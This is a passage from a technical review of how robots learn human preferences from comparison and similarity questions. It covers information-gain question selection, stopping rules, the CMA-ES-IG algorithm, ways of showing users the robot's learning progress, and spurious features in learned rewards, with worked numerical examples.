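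These results show that people find information-gain questions easier than volume-removal questions. Volume removal is a weak baseline, though, because it rates a menu of identical options as the best possible. Participants saw no random menus, so we cannot tell how much of the benefit comes from choosing questions well and how much from avoiding volume removal's near-ties.

### How many options should a menu have?

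A pick from $K$ options has only $K$ possible outcomes, so it can convey at most $\log_2 K$ bits. A complete ranking has $K!$ possible outcomes and can convey at most $\log_2(K!)$ bits.

| Options | Limit for a pick (bits) | Limit for a ranking (bits) | Pairs a user could compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 2.58 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 4.58 | 6 |
| 5 | 2.32 | 6.91 | 10 |

An answer reaches these limits only if the robot considers every outcome equally likely and the user never makes a mistake. In practice, answers yield much less information. In the example, ranking A, B and C yields 0.52 bits, compared with 0.36 for picking one of the three and 0.47 for picking between A and B. But picking between A and B requires only two videos, so it yields more information per video than the ranking, about 0.24 bits against 0.17.

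Longer menus also demand more of the user. Viewing time grows in proportion to the number of options, but the maximum information from a pick grows only with the logarithm of that number. Going from four options to eight doubles the viewing time and raises that maximum by one bit. The maximum for a ranking rises faster, but so does the number of comparisons, and the user has to remember a robot arm's first handover while watching its fifth. The choice rule has no term for this effort and assumes that people compare five options as carefully as two, so a robot that maximises information gain alone will tend to overrate long menus.

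### When should the robot stop asking?

Bıyık and colleagues include the user's effort by giving each question a cost, $c(Q)$, and subtracting it from the information gain. The cost could reflect the time an answer takes or how hard the question is to interpret. The robot asks the question with the highest value of

$$I(w; q \mid Q) - c(Q),$$

and it stops when even the best question has a negative value.

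Suppose the robot keeps asking the user to choose between A and B until the expected information from another answer falls below 0.1 bits. For the first answer, it is 0.47 bits. If the user picks A, the robot's estimated probability that they care about speed rises from 0.50 to 0.88, and the expected information from asking again is 0.21 bits. If the user picks A a second time, the expected information falls to 0.04 bits and the robot stops. If they pick B instead, the probability returns to 0.50, the expected information returns to 0.47 bits, and the robot continues.

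This is provably the right time to stop. Answers overlap in what they reveal, so a series of questions cannot yield more information than the sum of what each would yield if asked now. If the best question has a negative value after subtracting the burden of asking it, so does every other question, and so does any series. If the best question's value is zero or more, asking it loses nothing on average.

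This argument holds for a list of questions fixed in advance, but a robot chooses each question after seeing the previous answer, and one answer can make a later question more informative. Suppose a user cares about either the speed or the height of a handover, and the robot doesn't know which one matters or whether the user wants more or less of it. A question about speed gets a reliable answer from a user who cares about speed and a random one from a user who cares about height, so it yields 0.5 bits. A question about height yields the same, as does a third question that reveals which feature matters with 89% reliability. If the rule requires each question to yield at least 0.55 bits, the robot will ask nothing. Yet asking the third question and then following up on the feature it points to would yield 1.39 bits, more than the 1.10 required for two questions.

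The 2019 paper also claimed that choosing questions greedily is provably close to the best strategy. Bıyık and colleagues drop this claim in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, because information gain lacks the mathematical property the guarantee requires. They keep the stopping theorem, but it is safer to treat it as a rule of thumb.

A more practical difficulty is that the cost has to be in bits, and nobody knows how to convert ten seconds of a person's attention into bits. In its simulations, *Asking Easy Questions* gave a lower cost to questions whose options differed mainly in one feature, assuming that these are easier to interpret. The researchers set the overall level of the cost by finding where learning had levelled off for 100 simulated users, then tested the stopping rule on 100 others. The robot stopped close to the best moment, but this calibration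 relied on knowing the users' true weights. In *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025), an information-gain method used for comparison also needs a scale factor to make the costs of questions comparable with their gains.

In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) value a question by how much the answer should improve what the robot does next. The robot asks only if this expected improvement exceeds a threshold. A question can be informative without improving the robot's next action. After the user has picked A once, asking about A and B again is worth 0.21 bits but should not improve the next handover. If the user picks A again, the robot hands over the cup as it would have anyway. If they pick B, the belief returns to 0.50, and all three handovers have the same expected reward.

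Myers and colleagues tested the idea with 22 people in a driving simulator, where the car might ask whether to slow down or overtake. Participants rated whether the car asked at important decision points on a seven-point scale. The new method scored 5.3, compared with 4.0 for asking when the car was uncertain and 4.2 for asking at random. It also asked fewer questions, averaging 8.2, compared with 10.3 and 8.8 respectively. But it looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a pair of questions that would be useful together. The designer also sets its threshold by hand, trying values until the robot asks roughly the desired number of questions.

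### Finding a good menu in time

To estimate the information gain of a menu, the software draws $M$ sets of weights from its belief and calculates

$$I \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{m=1}^{M} P(\xi_k \mid Q, w_m)\, \log_2 \frac{M \cdot P(\xi_k \mid Q, w_m)}{\sum_{m'} P(\xi_k \mid Q, w_{m'})}.$$

This takes about as much computation as volume removal. But the 2019 experiments involved repeating the calculation for 500,000 randomly generated pairs of behaviours and 100 sets of weights, or 50 million combinations per question. Searching for new behaviours from scratch is even slower. In an experiment with 15 people and a Fetch robot, reported in the journal article, the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question using volume removal, and several participants complained about the wait. Participants preferred this system, which combined one demonstration with 15 questions,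 to one that learned from five demonstrations, but they did not rate it as significantly easier to use.

Preparing several questions at once shortens the wait. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, generated questions in batches of ten, using volume removal as the score. The average time per question fell from 79–189 seconds, depending on the task, to 4–6 seconds. Batching explains only part of this drop, because the batch methods also chose from behaviours generated in advance, while the slower method searched for new ones.

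The drawback of a batch is that the robot chooses the tenth question without knowing the first nine answers. Simply taking the ten highest-scoring questions makes this worse, because they are often near-copies of one another. In the handover example, asking about A and B once yields 0.47 bits, but asking twice yields only 0.69 in total. Bıyık and Sadigh tried three ways of spreading the questions out, all starting from the 200 highest-scoring ones:

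- **Medoids:** sort the questions into ten clusters and take the most central question from each.
- **Boundary medoids:** do the same using only the questions at the outer edge of the set.
- **Successive elimination:** find the two most similar questions, discard the one with the lower score, and repeat until ten remain.

With simulated users who sometimes made mistakes, successive elimination was the best batch method on average, and taking the top ten was the worst. All the batch methods did better than random questions but needed more answers than choosing one question at a time. Bıyık and Sadigh also had ten people answer 150 questions in the driving and tossing tasks. About 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and about 100 for tossing, which is a lot to ask of someone setting up a robot at home, even if the questions appear quickly.

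More recent work focuses on how the candidate behaviours are generated. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) draws several very different sets of weights from the robot's belief, calculates the best behaviour for each, and scores every pair by information gain. In the handover example, this produces A for a user who cares only about speed and B for one who cares only about clearance, so the most informative pair is among the candidates from the start. *CRED* also searches for the scene in which the competing weights lead to the most informative pair, for example by rearranging the objects on a simulated table or replacing a stretch of asphalt with grass.

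In one study, 25 people each answered six questions per task and method. The researchers told participants what to prefer, such as routes that avoid carrying coffee over electronics, so the learned reward could be compared with a known one. The table shows median results for CRED and for a version of the 2019 approach that used information gain to pick pairs of random motions in random scenes. Workload comes from the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about a task's demands.

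| Measure | CRED | Random motions and scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the true reward, tabletop | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Correlation with the true reward, delivery route | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Ease of choosing (out of 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in tabletop accuracy. Both methods selected pairs by information gain, so the difference in ease must come from the candidates. The random motions did not have to reach their goal, and Tung and colleagues report that people found them harder to interpret, although such motions had done well with simulated users in the delivery task. A question with high information gain may therefore still be hard for a person to answer. CRED needs more computation, because the software has to generate and score new behaviours for every scene it considers.

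In the handover study, Dennler and colleagues choose which behaviours to show without calculating information gain. Their algorithm draws many candidates from around its current best guess, sorts them into one cluster for each place on the menu, and shows the behaviour at the centre of each cluster. This takes very little computation and gives the user options that are far apart in the feature space. Whether the options also look different to the user depends on the learned features.

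### Easy according to whom?

A question with high information gain is easy according to the robot's model of the user, which may not match the actual person. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık and colleagues) names this as a limitation and suggests learning the model for each person. Information gain also depends heavily on the noise parameter $\beta$, which sets how reliably the modelled user picks the better option. At $\beta = 1$, asking about A and its near-copy is worth 0.007 bits. At $\beta = 10$ it is worth 0.47 bits, as much as asking about A and B at $\beta = 1$, and at $\beta = 100$ both questions are worth almost exactly 1 bit. If the designer assumes that users make no mistakes, the user's uncertainty disappears from the formula, and comparing 4.9 with 5.1 m/s becomes an ideal question again.

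Some systems assume that the user always answers correctly. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026), a robot is told "bring me a book" and sees several books. It can ask about their colour, size, shape, text, material or illustrations, and it selects the attribute with the highest information gain. Because the calculation assumes correct answers, it measures only how well an attribute separates the books. The researchers therefore account separately for how easy a question is to answer. They had 1,200 people look at a picture of an object, close it and rank the object's attributes by how memorable and useful for identification they were. When several attributes have the same information gain, the robot asks about the one that people ranked highest.

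The rankings have the advantage of coming from people rather than from a formula. But they only break ties, so the robot always asks about a slightly more informative attribute, even if users find that question much harder to answer. The rankings also measure what people remember about objects, which may differ from how accurately people answer a robot's questions. Merker and colleagues keep the 2019 criterion but change the model of the user to include which features the person is attending to.

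A robot can also learn which questions are easy from the ones people fail to answer. In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) include a "Can't decide" option when they ask people to compare a four-legged robot's gaits. A neural network learns from these responses which pairs people can judge, and the system then favours those pairs. It also trains new gaits from scratch after each round of questions, rewarding them for matching the user's preferences and for being easy to judge against earlier gaits.

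The network learns more than whether two gaits look different. People may see a clear difference between two gaits and still be unable to choose, because both are equally far from what they want. A handover user who values speed and clearance equally has the same trouble choosing between A and B, even though they look very different.

To find out where people's judgement fails, Kadokawa and colleagues showed five participants 105 pairs of gaits and asked which gait in each pair was closer to a reference video in body height and tilt. When the two gaits were almost equally close to the reference, participants chose "Can't decide" about 60% of the time. When the difference was large, all of them could choose. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time, even where the difference was smallest. Answers took about seven seconds on average. With only five participants, the exact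 thresholds are uncertain, but the results suggest that people can recognise many of the questions they would otherwise have to guess at.

The tests of learning speed used a simulated annotator with thresholds based on these results. At the strictest threshold, DAPPER needed the fewest questions. A version that did not reward gaits for being easy to judge needed more than three times as many, and the standard method of comparing motions from a single controller failed to learn the target gait within 2,000 questions. No person answered questions in that comparison, so there is still only indirect evidence that learning which gaits are easy to judge reduces the work for real users.

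The system also has to ask some hard questions before it can learn to avoid them. DAPPER uses "Can't decide" answers only to learn which pairs are hard to judge, not to estimate the user's preferences. But such answers also contain information about preferences. In the 2019 simulations, treating "About Equal" answers as evidence about the weights, rather than discarding them, improved learning in three of the four tasks.

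## Why might users see no progress even when the robot is learning?

A question can be informative and easy to answer but still mislead the user about what the robot has learned. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, describe a robot arm that puts away dishes. It has learned from earlier answers where to stack them, but not how high to carry them. Its most informative question compares a path that stays low and stacks the dishes with one that stays high and never stacks them. The user sees a plate in the wrong place and concludes that the robot still hasn't learned where to stack the dishes.

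Users judge the robot's progress by its menus, and with information gain those may not improve at all.

### How a better estimate can produce a worse menu

Information gain favours options that the robot currently rates equally and that lie far apart in the feature space. The geometry in the handover study by Dennler and colleagues implies that this combination keeps users from seeing progress. A tie alone would not do this, since three excellent handovers could also tie.

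Every possible behaviour can be represented as a point in a ball of radius 1, and the weights as an arrow of length 1 from its centre. A behaviour's reward is how far it lies along the arrow, from 1 at the tip, through 0 level with the centre, to −1 at the opposite end of the ball. Behaviours with equal rewards lie on a flat slice at right angles to the arrow. The slices are smaller near the tip, so two behaviours with a reward of 0.9 can be at most 0.87 apart, while two with a reward of 0 can be 2 apart, on opposite sides of the ball. An algorithm that selects for equal rewards and large distances therefore picks options with an expected reward of 0.

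While the estimate is poor, some of those options may turn out to be very good by the user's true weights. As the estimated arrow swings towards the true one, they all approach a true reward of 0. For a menu of two, the geometry gives these values:

| Alignment of the estimate | True reward of the robot's best guess | True reward of the better option on the menu |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | up to 1.00 |
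| 0.50 | 0.50 | up to 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | up to 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | up to 0.14 |

By the last row, the robot could show a nearly perfect handover, but it asks about two mediocre ones because it can already predict that the user would like the perfect one. The average reward of the two options is 0 in every row because they lie on opposite sides of the centre. Real behaviours don't fill a ball so neatly. A reward of 0 here means middling rather than bad, but a user who has answered twenty questions may reasonably expect better.

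### Searching for better behaviours

Another family of methods looks directly for behaviours that the user ranks highly. *CMA-ES*, short for Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy, is a general-purpose search algorithm that needs only an order of preference, not scores. Researchers have used it to tune exoskeletons so that walking takes less energy. In preference learning, each round has four steps:

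1. The software draws a few points at random from a bell-shaped cloud in the feature space, and the robot shows the corresponding behaviours.
2. The user ranks them.
3. The software moves the centre of the cloud, its mean, towards the behaviours that ranked highest.
4. It reshapes the cloud, stretching it in directions that seem to lead to preferred behaviours. It uses a record of earlier means to keep these changes consistent from round to round.

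Suppose the mean is at a speed of 0.5 and a clearance of 0.5, and the robot shows handovers at (0.7, 0.4), (0.5, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.5). A user who cares only about speed ranks them in that order. A simplified update that gives the top-ranked handover two-thirds of the weight and the next one-third would move the mean to (0.63, 0.47). The next menu would then be slightly faster on average, and the cloud would stretch along the speed axis.

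With this method, most random draws land near the mean, so the options tend to look alike and are harder to rank correctly. Under the choice rule, a user who values speed, with weights (2, 0), ranks the fast, halfway and wide handovers of the running example correctly with probability 0.49. For the three handovers just described, the probability is 0.28. If their speeds were 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45, it would be 0.19, barely better than the 0.17 for a random order. A wrong ranking also moves the mean in the wrong direction, so the next menu may be worse.

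Dennler and colleagues' own algorithm, *CMA-ES-IG*, changes the first step by having the robot show the centres of clusters of many draws instead of a few random draws. K-means finds the clusters by assigning each point to the nearest of several provisional centres, moving each centre to the average of its group, and repeating until the groups settle. In a one-dimensional cloud with a standard deviation of 1, three cluster centres lie at about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, whereas three random draws lie on average at −0.85, 0 and 0.85, and two of them often fall close together.

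The algorithm keeps only one part of information gain, the "IG" in its name: the preference for options that are far apart. It drops the requirement that they tie. The user's ranking then moves and reshapes the cloud and updates a separate Bayesian estimate of the weights. The robot uses this estimate to predict the user's favourite among all its behaviours, but not to choose the menu. Because the centres come from the cloud, they get closer together as it narrows, so late menus may again become hard to rank.

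### What the simulations found

Dennler and colleagues compared the three methods on 100 simulated users, who each ranked 30 menus of four options. All three methods estimated the weights with the same Bayesian update, so any differences came from the menus. The table shows alignment and menu quality (the average true reward of the options shown). Both are averaged over the whole session, so a method scores higher if it improves early.

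| Features | Alignment: information gain | Alignment: CMA-ES | Alignment: CMA-ES-IG | Quality: information gain | Quality: CMA-ES | Quality: CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | .928 | .908 | .882 | .00 | .74 | .82 |
| 8 | .849 | .847 | .810 | .00 | .69 | .73 |
| 16 | .606 | .692 | .718 | .00 | .60 | .67 |
| 32 | .374 | .457 | .517 | .00 | .45 | .53 |

The information-gain menus had an average reward of zero throughout, as the geometry predicts. CMA-ES-IG produced significantly better menus than both alternatives at every feature-space size. But with four or eight features, it learned the weights significantly less accurately than information gain did. Plain CMA-ES also had a higher mean alignment than CMA-ES-IG at these sizes, significantly so with eight features. The order reversed in larger spaces, and with 32 features CMA-ES-IG was significantly more accurate than both.

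Information gain also takes longer to choose a menu in larger spaces, because the software has to search for a good one. It took 0.4 seconds per query with four features and 6.3 seconds with 32, while CMA-ES-IG took about 5 milliseconds or less at every size. A 0.4-second wait hardly matters to someone about to watch three nine-second handovers, but a wait of several seconds before every menu might.

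The researchers then simulated four robotics tasks: landing a spacecraft, driving, designing a robot's face and choosing its voice. Each task used four features, but their source differed between tasks, such as a neural network or a set of hand-written facial parameters. CMA-ES-IG again produced the best menus, with average rewards of 0.47 to 0.66, while information gain stayed at 0.01 or below. In the first three tasks, CMA-ES-IG's alignment was only 0.012 to 0.015 lower than information gain's.

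Dennler and colleagues conclude that CMA-ES-IG was never worse by more than 0.03, a margin they considered too small for users to notice. That limit is doubtful for the voice task. The main results give alignments of .801 for CMA-ES-IG and .852 for information gain, a gap of .051, but the appendix gives .93 and .94.

### Did people notice the difference?

Fourteen people then taught two real robots. The JACO arm handed them objects, and Blossom, a small tabletop social robot, made gestures to express happiness, sadness and anger. Each person used all three algorithms with each robot, in random order and without knowing the algorithms' names. *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, reports that people spent five minutes with each algorithm before rating it.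 It describes the same 14 participants and gives the same results, so it doesn't provide independent support.

Participants rated *behavioural adaptation* (how much the robot seemed to develop because of their teaching) and ease of use, each using four statements. After finishing with each robot, they also ranked the three algorithms, which earned 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for last.

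| Measure | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural adaptation | 4.48 | 4.69 | 5.18 |
| Ease of use | 5.13 | 4.87 | 5.50 |
| Overall rank (0 to 2) | 0.63 | 0.89 | 1.48 |

CMA-ES-IG scored significantly higher than both plain CMA-ES and information gain on adaptation and overall rank. It was significantly easier to use than plain CMA-ES, but not significantly easier than information gain. This fits the idea that people find a menu easy to rank when its options are far apart, whether or not the options are good.

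Plain CMA-ES produced far better menus than information gain in simulation, but it did not score significantly higher on adaptation. Better menus may not be enough for people to see progress. If the options look alike, users may struggle to notice the improvement, or may make mistakes that slow it down. However, with 14 people, the study could easily have missed a real difference between the two methods.

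The ratings also suggest that users saw some progress with information gain, which scored above the scale's midpoint on adaptation. The paper gives the scale as 0 to 8 in one place and 1 to 7 in another, but the midpoint is 4 in both. One reason for the score may be the "View Predicted Best" button, which was available with every algorithm. It let users watch the robot's best guess at any time, so they could see progress that wasn't visible in the menus.

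The participants were a convenience sample of university students aged 19 to 32, and the researchers pooled the results from the two robots because the sample was small. Nobody knows the participants' true weights, so the study can't show which algorithm learned them most accurately. The JACO arm used four features and Blossom six. In simulation, information gain was more accurate with that many features, so people may have preferred the algorithm that learned their preferences less accurately.

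### Asking questions that show what the robot has learned

A robot can also keep information gain as a goal and add a second goal of keeping the user informed. Habibian and colleagues start from a simple model of how people read a menu, in which the user assumes that the robot is unsure about any feature that differs between the options and has learned any feature that stays the same.

To express this in numbers, the software works out the best behaviour for each set of weights it still considers plausible. It then records the mean and standard deviation of every feature across those behaviours, in a list called $z$. It makes the same list for the options in a question, $(\mu_Q, \sigma_Q)$. The model user expects the two lists to match:

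$$P(Q \mid z) \propto \exp\big(-\lVert (\mu_Q, \sigma_Q) - z \rVert^2\big).$$

In the dishes example, suppose the robot is certain that the distance from the stack should be 0, but its plausible heights average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. A question that shows both plates on the stack, at heights of 0.2 and 0.8, matches these beliefs exactly. If one plate is at a distance of 1 instead, the model user considers the question only 0.61 times as likely as the matching one. After three such questions the factor is 0.22, so the user has good reason to think that the robot knows less than it does.

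The robot then picks the question with the highest value of

$$I(w; q \mid Q) + \lambda\, b_H(z^*),$$

where $I$ is the information gain and $b_H(z^*)$ is the probability that the model user assigns to what the robot has actually learned. The designer sets $\lambda$, which determines how much keeping the user informed counts. In the example, the robot might compare a path that stays low with one that starts high and comes down to stack the dishes. Both paths stack correctly, and the answer still reveals which height the user prefers.

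A question can show the user what the robot knows without teaching the robot anything. For example, the robot could offer two paths that both stack the dishes, one going from low to high and the other from high to low. The user would see that the robot is undecided about height, but the paths have the same average height, so the robot would learn nothing from the choice. In simulation, robots that chose questions only to reveal what they knew learned roughly as slowly as robots that asked random ones. Robots that used the combined score learned as quickly as those that used information gain alone.

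Simulated users also learned no more about the robot's learning from information-gain questions than from random ones. They interpreted questions using the same model that generated the revealing questions, so this test favoured the new method. More useful evidence comes from an online survey in which 50 people watched sets of three revealing questions and correctly judged which preferences the robot was unsure about.

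Ten people then taught a Fetch arm three tasks, answering eight questions per task with each method. They rated the combined questions as easier, more revealing and better focused. Their ratings of how well the final behaviour matched their wishes did not differ significantly between the methods, but ten people may be too few to detect a modest loss of accuracy.

A second group of ten people could stop teaching the dish-stacking task whenever they thought the robot was ready, up to a limit of twelve questions. The robot had usually learned their preferences after two to four. When questions were chosen for information gain alone, participants answered all twelve and never chose to deploy the robot. At least eight of those answers were unnecessary, which is the clearest evidence that hidden progress wastes users' time. With the combined questions, participants deployed the robot after about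 six answers, still a few more than needed.

This approach depends on features that people can recognise. The robot in the dishes task used height and stacking distance, which a user can see. The JACO arm's learned features had no names, so users might not recognise when the arm was keeping one of them constant.

### Showing progress outside the menu

Robots can also reveal what they have learned without changing the questions they ask. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) studied people who taught a robot by demonstration. Whenever the teacher picked up an object to sort, the robot indicated which bin it expected the object to go into, and it moved faster when it was more confident.

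In an online study, 87 people taught a virtual character two sorting rules. Objects on an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects on an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. The effect on learning depended on what the character believed at the start:

- **It already favoured the nearest-bin rule:** feedback improved its final performance, because teachers spent more examples on the other rule.
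- **It had no initial bias:** feedback made no difference to its performance, but gave teachers a more accurate picture of what it had learned.
- **It could not perceive shape:** feedback lowered its performance. Teachers gave more examples of a rule that it could not learn, but they ended with a more accurate idea of its limits.

Seventeen people taught a real PR2 robot that used its gaze to signal its prediction and changes in speed to show its confidence. Only nine realised what the gaze meant, and some of the other eight thought the robot was nodding. Hardly anyone noticed the changes in speed. The robot learned better with this feedback from the nine who understood the gaze, but not from the other eight. Practice may explain part of that improvement, because everyone taught without feedback first.

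A more explicit signal avoids this confusion. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026), the robot shows two arrangements of a table and marks the one it rates as better. For example, it might show that it has learned to put the cup to the right of the plate. The system estimates what the teacher thinks the robot has learned, and picks the pair that should correct the largest error in that belief.

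Their 101 participants taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup. They took turns with a simulated second teacher whose lessons they couldn't see, so their idea of what the robot knew kept going out of date. Correcting this idea had a small positive effect on final alignment compared with making no statements (effect size 0.30) or summarising the robot's average belief (0.24). When the researchers counted only the improvement from participants' own teaching, corrections were still better than no statements, but not significantly better than summaries.

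Participants in that study created the comparisons themselves and worked from a picture of the correct arrangement. Someone who instead chooses from menus according to their own taste may benefit less from knowing what the robot has learned, because the robot decides what to ask next.

### Is visible progress worth some lost accuracy?

With 16 or more features, the simulations suggest that users don't have to choose between better menus and better estimates, because CMA-ES-IG produced both. With four features, users give up some accuracy for menus that improve. CMA-ES-IG's average alignment was 0.046 lower in the abstract task and less than 0.02 lower in three of the four robotics tasks.

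Giving up information does less harm late in learning than at the start, because the robot has little left to find out and each answer adds little. This is also when information-gain menus look worst. The combined score of Habibian and colleagues shifts the balance automatically. As the information gain of the available questions falls towards zero, the other term dominates and the questions become more revealing. For a robot with few, recognisable features, this seems a better compromise than accepting less informative menus from the beginning.

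A simpler remedy is to keep the information-gain menus and show the robot's best guess separately, which adds one video for the user to watch. Participants in the 14-person study had this option, through a "View Predicted Best" button, but still preferred CMA-ES-IG. They may not have pressed the button often enough, or they may have wanted the menus themselves to improve.

Visible progress is also poor evidence of learning. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some, the robot did not learn at all, but its scripted gaze and movements led people to believe that it did. They exaggerated their demonstrations and changed their timing for it. A high rating for behavioural adaptation therefore needs to be checked against a measure of accuracy, which the 14-person study could not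 provide.

An accurate display must also show when the robot is stuck. In another task, Habibian and colleagues secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. Participants who had answered twelve combined questions recognised that it had not learned this, while those who had answered information-gain questions were unsure about everything, including what it had learned. CMA-ES-IG has no comparable signal. If the robot lacks a feature that the user cares about, its menus can keep improving in every other respect, and the user may keep ranking them, hoping the remaining fault will disappear.

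## What do similarity judgements teach a robot that choices do not?

A robot that lacks a feature the user cares about can try to learn it from data. The most direct way is to train a neural network on the user's choices so that it learns the features and their weights together. The network takes the raw record of each behaviour as input, and training adjusts it until it gives the chosen behaviours a higher reward than the rejected ones. The network may learn a *spurious feature*, which correlates with the user's choices in the training data but did not influence them.

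Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough for toys. Every question shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the user always prefers the large one. A network that uses only colour predicts all of these answers. If the robot later finds a large blue box next to a small red one, it may reach for the red one.

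This can happen even with many answers. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained networks on 52,326 simulated comparisons per task. In a task where a robot feeds a person with a spoon, the network predicted 97.6% of the answers in a test set, but a robot that maximised the learned reward succeeded only 60% of the time, compared with 99% for one that maximised the true reward. Nearly all the recorded motions approached the mouth from the front, so the network had learned to reward movement in that direction, even past the mouth and behind the person's head. In a task where the robot scratches an itch, the network predicted 92.8% of test answers and the robot succeeded 1% of the time. The test comparisons came from the same collection of motions as the training comparisons and contained the same coincidences,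 so testing could not reveal that the network had relied on them.

Choices can leave features out even when there is no misleading coincidence. To a balanced user, who weights speed and clearance equally, the fast handover A (1, 0), the wide handover B (0, 1) and the halfway handover C (0.5, 0.5) are all worth the same. The network needs only the sum of speed and clearance to predict this user's choices, so it can discard the difference between them. If it does, the robot can't tell A, B and C apart, even for someone else in the household who cares only about speed.

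### What makes a set of features good?

*Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, by Bobu and colleagues, proposes four criteria for a representation. The names below come from *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler and colleagues, 2025), which used the criteria.

- *Completeness:* the features capture everything that matters to the person.
- *Simplicity:* a weighted sum of the robot's features is enough to recover the person's own, so the robot needs little data from them.
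- *Minimality:* the representation contains nothing irrelevant that could become a spurious feature.
- *Explainability:* people can find out what the features mean.

The review combines the first three in one score. If $\phi_R$ stands for the robot's features and $\phi_H$ for the person's, the score is

$$\psi = -\min_F \sum_{\xi} \big\lVert F^\top \phi_R(\xi) - \phi_H(\xi) \big\rVert^2 - \lambda \dim(\phi_R).$$

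The matrix $F$ is the best available translation from the robot's features to the person's, and the sum measures how much error remains after translating. The last term charges a price $\lambda$ for every feature the robot keeps. Here is the score for the three handovers, for a person whose own features are speed and clearance, with $\lambda$ set to 0.1:

| Robot's features | Translation error | Score |
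|---|---|---|
| Speed plus clearance | 1.0 | −1.1 |
| The sum, and speed minus clearance | 0 | −0.2 |
| The sum, the difference, and distance to an apple | 0 | −0.3 |

The robot doesn't need the person's exact features. The sum and difference of speed and clearance work just as well as speed and clearance themselves, because any weighted sum of one pair can be rewritten as a weighted sum of the other. An irrelevant feature like the apple does little harm in this formula, but when Tien and colleagues had a simulated arm reach for a target, its performance fell almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant features in the network's input.

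Nobody can calculate the score for a real user, because the user's features are in their head. Bobu and colleagues offer it as a definition of the goal and acknowledge that they have no practical way to solve it. The formula does not include explainability, which they argue takes little extra work once a good translation exists. The robot can show behaviours labelled with its translated features, but someone still has to put those features into words or pictures.

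### Asking which behaviours are alike

*SIRL* (Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning), by Bobu and colleagues in 2023, proposed asking people a question designed to teach only the features. It assumes that a person sees two behaviours as alike when the features that matter to that person are alike, even if the arm moves quite differently, and as different if even one of those features differs.

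When asked which two of A, B and a near-copy of A (0.9, 0.1) are most alike, the balanced user picks A and its near-copy. To reproduce that answer, the network must keep the difference between speed and clearance, which it could discard when it learned only from the user's choices. Bobu and colleagues argue more generally that the reward for one task may ignore features that matter in another, while a person's sense of similarity draws on everything they have in mind.

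A robot that asks for similarity judgements still needs varied behaviours to ask about. If every large box is red, a user who pairs two large red boxes and leaves out a small blue one could be judging by size or by colour. Adding a large blue box to the collection would let the robot learn which it is from a similarity judgement, but the robot could then learn it from a choice too.

The user picks the two most similar behaviours out of three because "are these two similar?" has no clear answer without a threshold. Two people may see the same difference between two handovers, but one may call them similar and the other different. Bobu and colleagues cite research showing that people are better at relative judgements of similarity than at yes-or-no or numerical ones.

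When a user picks the two most similar of three behaviours, the robot gets two comparisons, because each of the chosen two is closer to the other than to the third. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a variant in which one item is the reference and the user picks which of the other two is more like it. The answer gives only one comparison, but the user has to consider two pairs instead of three.

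### How an answer changes the features

A neural network gives every behaviour a position in the feature space, called its *embedding*. Training should bring behaviours that people judged alike closer together and push the others away. The usual tool is the *triplet loss*, a penalty that an answer incurs when the embeddings don't fit it:

$$L_{\text{trip}}(\xi_A, \xi_P, \xi_N) = \max\big(d(\xi_A, \xi_P) - d(\xi_A, \xi_N) + \alpha,\; 0\big).$$

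Here $d$ is the squared distance between two embeddings. The anchor $\xi_A$ should be closer to the positive example $\xi_P$ than to the negative example $\xi_N$, by at least the margin $\alpha$. A user who picks two behaviours out of three hasn't said which of them is the anchor. SIRL therefore calculates the loss twice, with each of the two as the anchor, and adds the results:

$$L_{\text{sim}} = L_{\text{trip}}(\xi_{P_1}, \xi_{P_2}, \xi_N) + L_{\text{trip}}(\xi_{P_2}, \xi_{P_1}, \xi_N).$$

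Suppose that each embedding is a single number and the margin is 1. Three handovers are at 0, 2 and −1, and the user judged the first two alike. With the handover at 0 as the anchor, the squared distance is 4 to its partner and 1 to the odd one out, so this part of the loss is 4 − 1 + 1 = 4. With the handover at 2 as the anchor, the squared distances are 4 and 9. Because 4 − 9 + 1 is negative, this part of the loss is 0, and the total is 4. If the software used only the handover at 2 as the anchor, the total would be 0, even though the handover at 0 is closer to the odd one out than to its partner.

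Training moves each point in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. For these values, that means moving the first handover up by 6 units, its partner down by 4 and the odd one out down by 2, all multiplied by a small step size. With a step size of 0.1, the points move as follows:

| | First of the pair | Second of the pair | Odd one out | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 2 | −1 | 4 |
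| After | 0.6 | 1.6 | −1.2 | 0 |

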